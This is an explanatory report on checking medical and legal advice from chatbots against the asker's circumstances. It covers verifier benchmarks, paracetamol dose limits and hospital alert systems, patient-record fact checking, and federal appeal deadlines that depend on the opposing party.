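The labels are also uncertain. All six annotators independently labelled a batch of 64 snippets, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.662 for the general label and 0.472 for the patient label. The lower figure is unsurprising, because judging a statement for a patient takes clinical knowledge and the annotators were not doctors. They had some guidance from doctors' verdicts on the original claims, but those verdicts did not separate whether a claim held in general from whether it held for the patient.

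Because the two labels differ so rarely, even a small amount of labelling error matters. If annotators got only the patient label wrong on 2% of snippets that should have matched, they would create about 50 false differences. The agreement batch can't rule out this much error. At the overall rate, its 64 snippets would include about three with differing labels. Even if the batch was chosen to include more, it provides little evidence of whether annotators agree on which snippets differ.

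The 1% figure is not an estimate of how often medical chatbots give advice that doesn't suit the asker. GPT-4o and Llama wrote these answers after seeing exam questions, which supply the facts needed to choose an answer. Someone typing a question at home may not mention a pregnancy or kidney disease. A statement that is wrong because of an unmentioned condition would not appear among the 22, since the annotators could only use what the question contained.

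### Showing the verifier the question and answer

Iqbal and colleagues score verifiers by false-class F1, which measures how well they find false statements. Precision *P* is the share of rejected statements that are really false, and recall *R* is the share of false statements that the verifier rejects. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A verifier that accepts everything scores zero, even though most statements in the set are true. A verifier that misses half the false statements and is wrong about half the statements it rejects has precision and recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.5.

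The verifiers in this experiment were GPT-5.4, run with high reasoning effort, and GPT-4o, an older and weaker model. They had no search tool. They saw either the claim alone or the claim with the user's question and the full answer, and replied "true" or "false". Neither model was trained on the data, so all three parts of the set can be used as evidence. Each cell below gives the score without context first, then the score with context.

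| Verifier and unit | Training split | Development split | Test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, single claims | 0.302 → 0.475 | 0.356 → 0.485 | 0.351 → 0.491 |
| GPT-5.4, snippets | 0.433 → 0.475 | 0.407 → 0.518 | 0.451 → 0.491 |
| GPT-4o, single claims | 0.328 → 0.338 | 0.361 → 0.321 | 0.382 → 0.222 |
| GPT-4o, snippets | 0.416 → 0.301 | 0.395 → 0.227 | 0.354 → 0.135 |

Context helped GPT-5.4 in every comparison. On single claims in the test split, it raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.140 but lowered GPT-4o's by 0.160. GPT-4o's result on single claims was not consistent across splits, as its score rose slightly on the training split, which holds about two-thirds of the claims. On snippets, GPT-4o's score fell in all three splits.

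Iqbal and colleagues describe GPT-4o's verdicts in this setting as nearly degenerate, meaning it gave almost the same verdict every time. That verdict was probably "true", because rejecting every test snippet would have scored about 0.24 against the general labels or 0.18 against the patient labels, and GPT-4o scored only 0.135.

A fluent answer can make each of its claims look plausible. The prompt forbids the verifier, GPT-4o, to treat the answer as evidence, but it may have done so anyway. GPT-4o also wrote half of the answers in the parent study, so it may have been checking some of its own work. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

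It also adds the question and the answer together. The question contains the patient's facts, while the answer mostly helps explain what a claim refers to. A third condition with the question but not the answer would have shown whether GPT-4o could use the patient's facts without seeing the chatbot's argument. The question alone is probably the more useful input for a checker of personal advice, though some claims would remain unclear without the answer.

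GPT-5.4's gain is weaker evidence than it first appears that the model can judge whether advice applies to a patient. Some claims, such as "The factors include the individual's age", are hard to judge without the full answer, which shows which factors are meant. Better verdicts on these claims would raise the score even if GPT-5.4 never compared a recommendation with the patient's history.

### How much grouping adds

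When shown only the claim or snippet, all six verifiers scored higher on the human snippets than on single claims, and the gain was statistically significant for the four strongest. Automatic snippets worked much less well. The pipeline that produced them, also called MedSNIP, uses GPT-5.4 to extract atomic claims and then group them.

| Verifier | Single claims | Human snippets | Automatic snippets |
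|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.340 | 0.389 | 0.350 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.330 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.238 | 0.278 | 0.201 |

GPT-5.4 kept its gain when claims were grouped automatically, but four of the other five models scored lower than they had on single claims. The scoring also favours the automatic snippets because it leaves out any that combine claims with conflicting human labels, where a false detail is hardest to spot among true ones.

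Among the three patterns that merge claims, GPT-5.4 improved most on causal and conditional chains, from 0.304 on single claims to 0.387 on snippets. This pattern may help explain why grouping might work, but annotators also replaced pronouns and supplied names as they grouped the claims, and the clearer wording could explain part of the improvement.

To separate the effect of rewording from that of grouping, Iqbal and colleagues reworded each claim to stand alone without merging it with neighbouring claims. In causal and conditional chains, GPT-5.4 scored 0.245 on the original claims, 0.279 on the reworded claims and 0.383 on the snippets, so rewording alone accounts for 25% of the gain from original claims to snippets. It accounts for 26% across all three merging patterns and 94% across the patterns that keep claims separate, where there is nothing to group.

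The study attributes the remainder to grouping, but part of it may come from the scoring. A merged snippet is false if one important part is false, so merging raises the share of false items. In the parent data, 6.5% of single claims about consumer questions and 10.0% of those about vignettes are false, compared with 13.6% of snippets under the general label. False-class F1 rises with that share even if the verifier doesn't improve. A hypothetical verifier that rejects 60% of false items and 15% of true ones would score 0.41 with 10% false items and 0.47 with 13.6%. That difference is more than half the size of GPT-5.4's gain from human snippets.

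Grouping also adds little once GPT-5.4 can see the question and answer. It then scored 0.475 on both single claims and snippets in the training split, and 0.491 on both in the test split. In the development split, it scored 0.033 higher on snippets. Merging claims and showing the full answer seem to fix many of the same problems caused by decomposition. A merged snippet still has a practical advantage, because a search engine can use the restored condition to find evidence.

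The benefit also depends on answer length. With automatic grouping, GPT-5.4 gained 0.114 on MedSNIP-Bench, where the median answer has 244 words. It gained 0.026 on MedHallu, where the median medical answer has 29 words, and nothing on HealthFC, a set of consumer health claims that are nearly all single sentences. A short claim that was never split has lost no condition for grouping to restore, but it may still be wrong for the person asking.

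Grouping claims into snippets reduces the number of verdicts needed, but making the snippets costs money. When GPT-5.4 both made and checked the snippets on MedSNIP-Bench, the whole process cost 19.1% more than checking single claims. When the small open model GPT-OSS-20B made the snippets and GPT-5.4 checked them, it cost 34.1% less.

### A verifier told to ignore the patient

Iqbal and colleagues also tested a verifier that can search the web and PubMed for up to five rounds before answering true, false or "abstain". It receives the snippet and the shared-context record, which includes the patient's age, history and medicines, but the verifier is still prompted to judge only whether the snippet is true in general.

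That instruction conflicts with the patient label, since a verifier that follows it should accept the clozapine statement. The prompt counts a wrong target population as a serious error, which could help if the snippet names the wrong group of patients, but not if it gives a sound general rule and the patient is an exception.

Abstaining also can't replace an undetermined verdict, because the verifier abstains when it lacks evidence rather than when it lacks facts about the asker. For example, a leaflet might state clearly that a dose depends on kidney function, but if the asker never mentioned their kidneys, the correct verdict is still undetermined.

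Search did not noticeably improve the overall score. On the test split, GPT-5.4 scored 0.491 without search and 0.497 with search, where it gave verdicts on 97% of the snippets. Counting only verdicts with at least 90% confidence raised the score to 0.552 but left 39% of the snippets unscored. The study doesn't report whether the unscored snippets included those whose two labels differ.

The paper does not state which of the two labels its main scores use. The general label seems more likely, because the retrieval prompt specifies general truth and a verifier that sees only the claim has no information about the patient. If so, the single claims and the snippets are also judged by different standards of correctness, because the doctors labelled the claims with the patient's question and a reference answer in view, while the snippets would be scored as general statements.

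The choice of label could make a better checker look worse. Imagine a verifier that judges general truth perfectly. Against the general labels it scores 1. Against the patient labels, using the estimated counts above, it correctly rejects 242 snippets, wrongly rejects 102 and misses 22. Its score is

$$\frac{2\times242}{2\times242+102+22}\approx0.80.$$

This verifier catches none of the 22 applicability errors, but its 0.80 is far above the 0.491 that GPT-5.4 reached on the test split when given the question and answer. A verifier can therefore score high overall on the patient labels without being able to detect this kind of error. Conversely, a verifier that judged every snippet perfectly for the patient would score 1 against the patient labels but only 0.80 against the general ones, so replacing the general checker with the one patients need would look like a drop in performance.

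The study reports no separate scores for the snippets whose labels differ, so it doesn't show whether either GPT-5.4 or GPT-4o can recognise a generally true statement as wrong for a patient. The test split alone is hardly large enough to settle this. If the estimated 22 applicability errors are spread evenly through the set, about four are in the test split, and one changed verdict would move the detection rate by about 25 percentage points.

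## Doses and blood-test ranges that depend on the person

Dosing guidance gives many of its conditions as numbers, so readers can see exactly which facts about a person can make a generally true statement false. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is a painkiller that most people can take safely, but too much of it damages the liver. A chatbot that answers "You can take 1 g of paracetamol four times a day" has given the usual adult maximum, but whether that is true for the asker depends on their age, weight and any illness.

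### One dose for six people

Cabrera-Diaz, Zaugg and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose*, give the adult limits from official product information. The maximum single dose is 1 g or 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the daily maximum is 4 g or 60 mg/kg. If the lower limit always applies, the daily maximum in milligrams for an adult who weighs *w* kilograms is

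$$D(w)=\min(4000,\,60w),$$

so weight matters for anyone under about 67 kg.

Other guidance adjusts for weight only below 50 kg. *Paracetamol dosing for adult patients under 50 kg*, a safety notice from Ireland's health service (HSE), sets limits for light adults and people with liver disease. *Prescribing weight-adjusted oral paracetamol in adults* (2022), from the British Association for the Study of the Liver (BASL), uses weight bands and adds a rule for poor kidney function. The child's limit in the table below comes from the product information for one 500 mg tablet on Medthority, a website for health professionals. The people asking the questions are invented, and the table is not medical guidance.

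| Asker | Limit | "1 g four times a day" |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, 70 kg, no risk factors | 1 g, four times a day (BASL) | True |
| Child of 12, 45 kg | 500 mg at a time, 2 g a day (Medthority) | False |
| Adult, 45 kg | 675 mg, four times a day (HSE), or up to 1 g, three times a day (BASL) | False under both |
| Adult, 70 kg, scarred liver that still works (compensated cirrhosis) | 1 g, three times a day (HSE) | False |
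| Adult, 70 kg, advanced liver disease (decompensated cirrhosis) | 1 g, twice a day (HSE) | False |
| Adult, 70 kg, kidney filtration rate (eGFR) below 30 | 1 g, four times a day, at least six hours apart (BASL) | True only with that spacing |

The child and the light adult weigh the same but have different limits, so a checker needs both age and weight. In the kidney example, the daily total can stay at 4 g, but advice to take a dose every four hours would be false. The product information that Cabrera-Diaz and colleagues cite also requires a lower dose in end-stage kidney disease, so a checker needs to know how severe the disease is.

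Guidance for light adults conflicts. For a 45 kg adult, BASL's table allows "1 g three times a day", but HSE limits each dose to 675 mg. *Unintentional paracetamol overdose in adult inpatients with low bodyweight*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes a wider disagreement. The UK medicines regulator held that a weight under 50 kg was not in itself a reason to reduce an oral dose. Advice for GPs nevertheless proposed lower doses in August 2020, but its publisher later withdrew them. Knowing more about the asker would not resolve such a conflict, so a checker should report it and name the guidance it used.

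### Which facts to establish first

A checker should identify the product before it asks about the person. The tablet listed on Medthority has an adult maximum of 3 g a day, so the advice to take "1 g four times a day" is false for everyone who takes it.

Age comes next because it determines whether adult limits apply. If the asker is 12, the checker can reject the claim without knowing anything else. But the boundary between groups isn't always clear. The Medthority tablet's adult dose is for people aged 16 and over who weigh more than 55 kg, and its child dose is for people aged 10 to 15 who weigh 40 to 55 kg, so a 16-year-old who weighs 50 kg fits neither group.

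For an adult, the checker then needs to know the person's current weight, followed by whether they have liver disease and at what stage. HSE also limits adults of 50 kg or more to three doses a day if they are dehydrated or chronically malnourished, have alcohol use disorder, or take certain medicines. Kidney function determines how far apart the doses should be. Several conditions can apply at once, and HSE's notice doesn't explain how to combine them. For a 45 kg adult with decompensated cirrhosis, a cautious checker could use the lower dose and the smaller number of doses, which gives 675 mg twice a day.

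The last fact is how much paracetamol the asker has already taken. Two prescriptions can each be within the limit while their total exceeds it. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Disabling prescribing system alerts may have led to hospital paracetamol overdose* reports that Paula Hughes died in January 2022 after a medication error in a London hospital. Doctors had prescribed both paracetamol and co-codamol, which contains paracetamol, and nurses gave her the two together three or four times.

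A checker can sometimes reject the dose based on one fact about the asker, but needs all the relevant facts to accept it. If the asker gives only an age of 34 and a weight of 70 kg, the correct verdict is "undetermined", even though most people of that age and weight could take the dose.

### How prescribing software checks a dose

Hospital software can take these facts from the patient's record instead of asking for them. Cabrera-Diaz and colleagues studied a tool that monitored paracetamol doses in a Swiss hospital in 2017. It calculated its verdicts from coded rules, without a language model. Every five minutes, it looked for new doses given to adults, added up the doses from the previous 24 hours, compared the total with the patient's weight and measured the time between doses.

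The tool produced 64,921 alerts for 8,108 patients, or about 178 a day. A patient could trigger several kinds of alert.

| Alert | Number (share of all alerts) | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| No weight on record | 24,930 (38.4%) | 4,481 |
| More than 60 mg/kg in 24 hours | 18,036 (27.8%) | 1,610 |
| Latest weight more than 14 days old | 11,978 (18.5%) | 2,722 |
| Less than 4 hours between doses | 7,818 (12.0%) | 1,460 |
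| 4–5 g in 24 hours | 1,715 (2.6%) | 873 |
| More than 5 g in 24 hours | 236 (0.4%) | 128 |
| Dose impossible to calculate | 208 (0.3%) | 51 |

On weekdays a pharmacist reviewed the alerts, except those for a missing weight, and decided whether to contact a doctor. This took about 30 minutes a day and led to 532 recommendations over the year. Doctors accepted 78% of the 471 whose outcome the hospital could assess.

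The recommendations amount to only 0.8% of the alerts, but this understates how many were useful, because the same problem could trigger repeated alerts and the pharmacist reviewed the 60 mg/kg alerts only for patients under 60 kg. Even so, Cabrera-Diaz and colleagues concluded that the tool produced too many alerts to send straight to doctors.

A search of the year's records for overdoses found 39 patients who had received more than 5 g in a calendar day, and the tool had flagged 34 of them. It had flagged only 28.3% of the 2,276 patients who received between 4 g and 5 g. One cause of the missed cases was that nurses could record a dose up to an hour before giving it. The tool detected the new entry but left the dose out of the total because the scheduled time had not yet come. An alert about short intervals could also hide one about the total dose.

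### Missing and outdated weights

Missing or old weights accounted for 57% of the alerts. An alert for a missing weight is a kind of undetermined verdict, since the tool has a rule but lacks a fact it needs. The tool reported a missing weight for about a third of patients, but Cabrera-Diaz and colleagues later found a weight in the record for 92.2%. Some of those weights may have been recorded after the dose. A programming fault also caused some of the alerts, because the tool did not check for earlier weights when staff missed a scheduled weighing.

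If the latest weight was more than 14 days old, the tool displayed it but did not calculate the dose per kilogram. These two faults help explain why it flagged only 688 of the 911 patients under 60 kg who received more than 60 mg/kg in a day.

An old weight can still be enough to judge a dose. If a woman weighed 45 kg three weeks ago and now receives 4 g a day, she would have to have gained more than 21 kg for that dose to fall within 60 mg/kg. The tool could have calculated a provisional result from the old weight and asked staff to weigh her again.

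Even a recent weight can be misleading. The HSIB report describes Dora, an 83-year-old woman whose hospital doctors prescribed 1 g of paracetamol four times a day in January 2020. Nobody weighed her until day 12, when she was 40.5 kg. She was 39.7 kg eight days later and 37.0 kg five days after that, so a tool that accepts weights up to 14 days old would still have accepted the first one. BASL later set a maximum of 2 g a day at 40 kg or less and 3 g from 41 to 49 kg. Dora's first weight falls between these bands, so software that applies the table needs a rule for weights between 40 and 41 kg.

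Staff did not always use the right weight even when they had it. On 31 January, a member of the pharmacy team noticed Dora's low weight and asked for a lower dose of heparin, which prevents blood clots, but not of paracetamol. Her GP's records showed that she weighed 35 kg in 2017, but when the GP simulated the same paracetamol prescription for a 35 kg patient, the software gave no warning. Hospital staff were making the applicability error without any chatbot. They told the investigators that the "vast majority" of patients weighed more than 50 kg, and one described prescribing a "blanket 1g".

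Dora died in February 2020. The coroner concluded that her paracetamol prescription was too high and had contributed to her death. A liver specialist who advised HSIB attributed the damage to sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, rather than to low body weight, because her earlier blood tests had shown no harm from the same dose. Her case is therefore good evidence of how a dose check can fail, though it gives weaker support for 50 kg as the right threshold.

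HSE counted 248 reported incidents involving paracetamol and patients under 50 kg from 2021 to 2025. Two patients needed treatment and recovered. Wrong and missing patient weights were recurring problems.

"Weight" can also mean different things. BASL's table uses dry weight, which excludes excess fluid, so the scale reading may be too high for a patient whose illness causes fluid retention. *A Quality Initiative to Improve Appropriate Medication Dosing in Pediatric Patients* describes a system that suggests using a different weight for some drugs when a child has obesity. One option, adjusted weight, is normally ideal weight plus a fraction of the difference between actual and ideal weight, here 0.4. A checker that receives only "60 kg" can't determine which kind of weight it is.

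### Why doctors override alerts

Override rates are best documented for alerts about drug interactions, not doses. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, hospital doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. In 33.0% of these overrides, they said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in 27.1% they said they would adjust the dose if a reaction occurred. An override can therefore mean that a doctor read the alert, followed its advice and still prescribed the drug. In another 25.7%, the patient had already tolerated the combination, which the alert apparently did not reflect.

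*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined whether doctors and other prescribers in US primary care practices were justified in overriding drug interaction alerts. They accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts between 2009 and 2011. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate, but the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the percentage may not hold for everyone else. Some of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or dangerously low blood pressure.

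Too many alerts can make doctors overlook important ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. But leaving alerts off can let errors through, as the Hughes case suggests. NHS England assumed that the hospital had not switched on its alert for duplicate paracetamol prescriptions, and thought the alert would probably have prevented the error.

*Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for prescribing to children. If a dose falls outside the permitted range, the doctor must retype the exact figure before the order can proceed, which is one way to keep the warning from becoming a routine click. This allows justified exceptions while catching a misplaced decimal point. It would not catch a dose based on the wrong weight, because the doctor would enter the same wrong figure twice.

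### When a blood result counts as normal

Doctors can check for liver damage from paracetamol with a blood test for alanine transaminase (ALT), an enzyme that damaged liver cells release. The normal range for this test, like a dose limit, can depend on the person. If a laboratory sets the upper limit at 35 units per litre for women and 50 for men, a result of 42 is high for a woman but normal for a man.

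A blood-test result within the right range can still lead to a wrong conclusion. HSIB gives an expected ALT range of 10 to 35 for Dora, whose result was 28 on 4 February and 567 two days later. On 4 February, it would have been correct to tell her that an ALT of 28 is normal, but dangerous to tell her that her dose was therefore safe. Checking whether the dose was safe also requires considering her weight, her infection and how much she was eating.

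A patient's earlier results can also help in interpreting a blood test. HSE describes a 78-year-old woman of 34 kg who received four 1 g doses in 24 hours, twice the maximum for her weight. Her ALT rose to 3,200, from 26 the month before. A smaller rise might be unusual for the patient but still within the general range. A checker can notice such a rise only if the record includes the earlier result and its date.

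### Planted mismatches in medication advice

Dose software works with numbers in fixed fields, but chatbot advice and drug leaflets are free text. Kothari (2026), in *Contextualized Divergence Detection in Health Advice*, a master's thesis at Dartmouth College, tested whether language models could find mismatches between such advice and leaflets. The dataset has 10,545 samples, which combine user profiles, consumer medication guides and statements of advice. It builds on work at Dartmouth by Gatto, Basak and Preum (2022), who compared pieces of health advice with one another. They noted that people with both diabetes and high blood pressure often receive conflicting advice about diet.

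Kothari generated four kinds of mismatch, called direct, conditional, temporal and sub-typical. The examples here are invented, based on the ordinary meanings of those names. Advice to take a drug that the guide forbids would be a direct mismatch. Telling a 45 kg adult to take 1 g of paracetamol four times a day would be a conditional mismatch, since that dose is right only for heavier adults. Telling someone with an eGFR of 25 to take paracetamol every four hours would be a temporal mismatch. A sub-typical mismatch presumably involves a category and one of its members, as when someone who must avoid grapefruit is told to eat more fruit.

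Timing rules often combine several conditions. *ActSafe (2023)*, a study of whether patients follow such rules, gives the example of taking a drug two hours before meals, three times a day and four hours apart. Checking this rule requires the times of meals and earlier doses, which a profile of age, weight and illnesses does not include.

Kothari compared several ways of using language models. For large models, the most accurate and robust method was to retrieve passages from the guides and filter them for relevance. This is plausible because a leaflet contains many rules for other people, and filtering can pick out the rule that applies. Agents, which work through the problem in several steps, gave answers that were easier to interpret but less accurate. Smaller models needed fine-tuning, or extra training on examples of the task. The models repeatedly had trouble with hedged wording, timing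 and inconsistencies between profiles and advice.

Because the mismatches are synthetic, these results are better evidence about which method to try than about how well it would work for real users. A program that plants errors may leave traces in the wording, and fine-tuning could teach a model to recognise those traces instead of comparing the advice with the profile, so Kothari's ranking could change on unaltered advice.

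Real mismatches may also be much rarer. In the medical answers with separate general and patient labels, only about 1% of snippets were probably true in general but false for the patient. Suppose a detector catches 90% of mismatches and wrongly flags 10% of sound advice. Its flags would be correct 90% of the time if half the items were mismatches, but only about 8% of the time if 1% were. At the lower rate, its users would face the same alert fatigue as hospital doctors.

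A profile written for a test, like an exam question, also tends to contain the fact that matters. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice? (2026)* judges advice from real conversations using a profile built from each user's earlier chats. The profile keeps lasting facts, such as chronic illness and family situation, and leaves out one-off events. Such a profile would keep a mention of liver disease but probably lose yesterday's mention of a cold remedy that contained paracetamol, and a dose check needs both.

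### Checking statements about the patient

Every check so far assumes that the facts about the patient are right. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests such facts against the patient's health record. It can check whether a patient has liver disease, for example, but not whether a particular dose is safe for someone with that disease.

VeriFact splits both a text about a patient and the notes in the patient's record into statements. For each statement in the text, it retrieves the most relevant facts from the record, with their dates and note types. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then labels the statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". In one example, a summary of a 77-year-old man's hospital stay attributed his need for a breathing tube to worsening septic shock. The nurses' notes showed that staff had inserted the tube for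 a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the statement "Not Supported". It labelled a statement that he had arrived with vomiting "Not Addressed" because the retrieved notes did not mention it.

Chung and colleagues tested the system on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Each patient had one summary written by a clinician and one by a language model. They split the summaries into 13,290 statements, some whole sentences and others atomic claims. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, and the group spent 1,618 hours on the task.

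| Statements | Agreement between clinicians | Agreement where at least one chose "Not Supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, atomic claims | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Model-written, sentences | 84.7% | 31.4% |
| Clinician-written, atomic claims | 73.3% | 33.2% |
| Clinician-written, sentences | 66.6% | 32.1% |

The clinicians who wrote the original summaries could draw on conversations and outpatient notes missing from the test record, so a statement in those summaries could be true without any support in the record. This probably explains part of the lower agreement on the summaries.

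The figures in the last column are low partly because they exclude every statement that all three clinicians found supported. But they also suggest that the clinicians rarely agreed on errors. If one clinician chooses "Not Supported" and the other two choose "Supported", only one of the three pairs agrees, which gives 33.3%. The figures are all close to this value, as they would be if most "Not Supported" labels came from one clinician disagreeing with the other two.

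VeriFact matched the final labels, which came from majority votes and adjudication, on up to 92.7% of statements. Chung and colleagues compare this with the 88.5% agreement between clinicians and suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task. But the two percentages measure different things. If each clinician matched the correct label on 94% of statements and made mistakes independently, two of them would agree on only about 88% of statements, although both were more accurate than VeriFact. A fair comparison would score individual clinicians against final labels they had not helped to decide.

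VeriFact also treats the record as true. If a nurse enters the wrong weight, the system can confirm a statement that repeats the mistake. Outdated facts cause a similar problem. On 2 February, a note from 20 January would have supported the statement that Dora weighed 40.5 kg, although her weight had since fallen to 37.0 kg. VeriFact gives the model each note's date, so the model could detect the change, but only if someone had weighed her again and the search had retrieved the new entry.

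## A court appeal deadline that depends on who the other party is

Whether legal advice is correct can depend on who the other party is. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The court entered judgment on 1 May 2026, and the person asks whether they have 30 days to file a notice of appeal. One sample answer is yes, with a citation to Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule is real and sets a 30-day limit for most civil cases, but this person has 60 days because the VA is a federal agency.

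### The 30-day rule and its exception

Both periods appear in the current rule text, which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reprints in its *Federal and Local Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2026). Rule 4(a)(1)(A) requires a notice of appeal within 30 days after the court enters judgment, "except as provided in" several other provisions. One of these, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days if one of the parties is the United States, a US agency, or a federal officer or employee sued in an official capacity. The 60 days also apply if a party is a current or former federal officer or employee sued personally for something connected with their federal duties. The longer period applies to "any party", so the VA would also have had 60 days if it had lost.

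Recent amendments did not change the 30-day or 60-day period. A notice from the District Court of Guam (2025) lists Rules 6 and 39 as the appellate rules that changed in December 2025, and an order of the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amends only a form, effective December 2026. The findings in the U.S. Congress' *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011* (2011) also give 30 days as the time for "most civil actions" and 60 days for all parties when the United States, its officer or its agency is among them. The 30-day claim is therefore true for most people, but accepting it for this asker is an applicability error.

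Thirty days from 1 May 2026 is Sunday 31 May, so under the counting rules the deadline moves to Monday 1 June. Sixty days is Tuesday 30 June. If an asker who has 60 days is wrongly told in early May that they have 30, they may file earlier than necessary. If they are told this on 10 June, they may abandon an appeal that they still have almost three weeks to file.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because someone who lost to a private company and believed they had 60 days could miss the real deadline by a month. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules, which proposes changes to these rules, describes the periods as jurisdictional, meaning a court has no power to hear a late appeal. Rule 4 lets a district court extend the time, but only if the party asks within 30 days after the deadline and shows excusable neglect or good cause.

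Even "You have until 30 June" may be wrong for the asker. If either side filed a timely motion for a new trial, or certain other motions after the judgment, the 60 days start when the court enters its order on the last of them. The question doesn't mention any such motion, so a checker can't confirm 30 June until the asker says whether anyone filed one. The checker can still reject 1 June, because a motion would only move the deadline later. In their model answer for this question, Taranukhin and Shwartz give the 60-day rule and tell the asker to verify the parties and count the days properly. They don't mention later motions there, although they do in their model answer for a case against a private company.

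### How the wrong answer passes a citation check

A checker can confirm that Rule 4(a)(1)(A) exists, that it concerns civil appeal deadlines, and that its 30-day deadline matches the one in the answer without knowing whom the asker sued.

Checks that courts impose on lawyers can have the same limit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida amended its court rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who relied on the 30-day rule in a VA case could meet that requirement, at least if "accurately" refers only to the citation and the rule's wording.

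Checking that the cited source supports the sentence is a stronger check. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, distinguishes answers that describe the law incorrectly from "misgrounded" ones, which describe it correctly but cite a source that doesn't support them. A grader who reads only the general statement and the cited paragraph could still miss the VA error, because the paragraph gives 30 days as the ordinary rule.

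A strict verifier could reject any unqualified 30-day claim because of the words "except as provided in", but that rejection would be wrong for anyone who had sued a private company.

### Claim, authority and context

The VA answer lacks what Taranukhin and Shwartz call "warrant". They define it as a relation between a consequential claim *c* and the authority *a* offered for it, in a legal context *k*. A claim is consequential if it could affect what the user does. "Your appeal is due within 30 days" is consequential, while "Appeal deadlines vary" usually isn't. The relation, written *W(c, a, k)*, holds only if the authority meets five conditions.

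| Condition | Rule 4(a)(1)(A), cited for "Your appeal is due within 30 days" |
|---|---|
| The authority exists | Met |
| It applies in the relevant jurisdiction | Met, since this is a federal case |
| It is current on the date of analysis | Met for a judgment of May 2026 |
| It has the legal status that the answer attributes to it | Met, since it is a binding rule |
| It supports the claim in this context | Not met, because a federal agency is a party |

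*W(c, a, k)* is false if any condition fails, so an answer that meets four of five conditions doesn't score 80%. It also depends on the authority, unlike *V(c, k)*, which judges only a claim and a context. "Your appeal is due within 60 days" is true for the asker if no later motion has changed the starting date, but it lacks warrant if the only source is the 30-day provision. Warrant is therefore stricter than truth for the asker, which is useful when a reader needs to check the source.

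A benchmark item built on this definition would record the context in named fields for the jurisdiction, the forum (the court or other body dealing with the case), the date of analysis, the procedural posture (the stage the case has reached), the available sources, and any metadata about those sources. A separate scenario field would hold the user's prompt, the type of user, the area of law, the relevant facts, and the task.

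The other party's identity has no field of its own, so it would go under "relevant facts". A program that passed only the context fields to a verifier would keep the court and the date but lose the fact that makes the 30-day answer wrong. A field for each party and its legal status would prevent this for appeal deadlines.

The other party's status can be hard to establish. Suppose the asker had sued a VA manager personally. Whether the 60-day period applied could then depend on whether the manager's conduct was connected with federal duties, and a court might decide after day 30 that it wasn't. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules added two safe harbours to address this risk. The 60-day period applies whenever the United States represents the officer or employee at the time of judgment or files the appeal for that person. The record for this claim would therefore need to show who represented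 the manager as well as who employed them.

The date of analysis matters because rules change. Eid's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (2026) covers a possible change to the part of Rule 4 that lets courts reopen the time to appeal for someone who never received notice of the judgment. If the change takes effect, an answer about reopening that was correct in May 2026 may become wrong. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend keeping a copy of each source as it stood on the recorded date, so an old question can remain valid as a question about the old law.

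### Seven labels for support

A verdict of "not supported" doesn't show whether to fix the claim, find another source or ask the user for more information. The proposed scheme therefore uses seven labels to describe how an authority relates to a claim in its context. The examples below, several of them invented, apply these labels to appeal deadlines.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and the user's situation meets its conditions | Rule 4(a)(1)(B), for a 60-day limit when a US agency is a party |
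| Inferential support | The claim follows through a definition, exception or cross-reference | Two parts of Rule 4 together, for "Your 60 days run from 20 June", when the court denied a timely motion for a new trial |
| Partial support | The source supports a narrower claim or only one element of the claim | Rule 4(a)(1)(A), for "Your appeal is due within 30 days" in the VA case |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | Rule 4(a)(1)(B), for "Cases against federal agencies have a 30-day limit" |
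| No address | The source covers the topic but not the claim | A VA web page that explains appeals without giving a court deadline |
| Out of scope | The source doesn't apply because of its jurisdiction, date, forum, posture or status | A state court's 30-day rule, cited for this federal appeal |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none resolves the question | A 60-day claim where courts disagree on whether the government's interest is enough |

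In the VA case, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives the answer partial support because it establishes a narrower claim, that ordinary federal civil appeals are due within 30 days. An editor can fix the answer by restoring that limit and adding the exception for federal parties. A state court's 30-day rule is out of scope, even if its wording matches the answer exactly, because it can't set the deadline for a federal appeal. Narrowing the claim wouldn't help, so the editor needs a different source.

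The boundary between these labels is less clear than the examples suggest. An annotator could argue that Rule 4(a)(1)(A) is out of scope in the VA case because its opening words exclude cases under Rule 4(a)(1)(B). But the grounds for "out of scope" don't include a party's identity, and Taranukhin and Shwartz use almost exactly this case to illustrate partial support. Another annotator might read the two provisions together and choose "contradiction". The 30-day claim is unwarranted under all three labels, so the disagreement would change the diagnosis but not the verdict. A wrong diagnosis could still lead a developer to fix the wrong part of the system.

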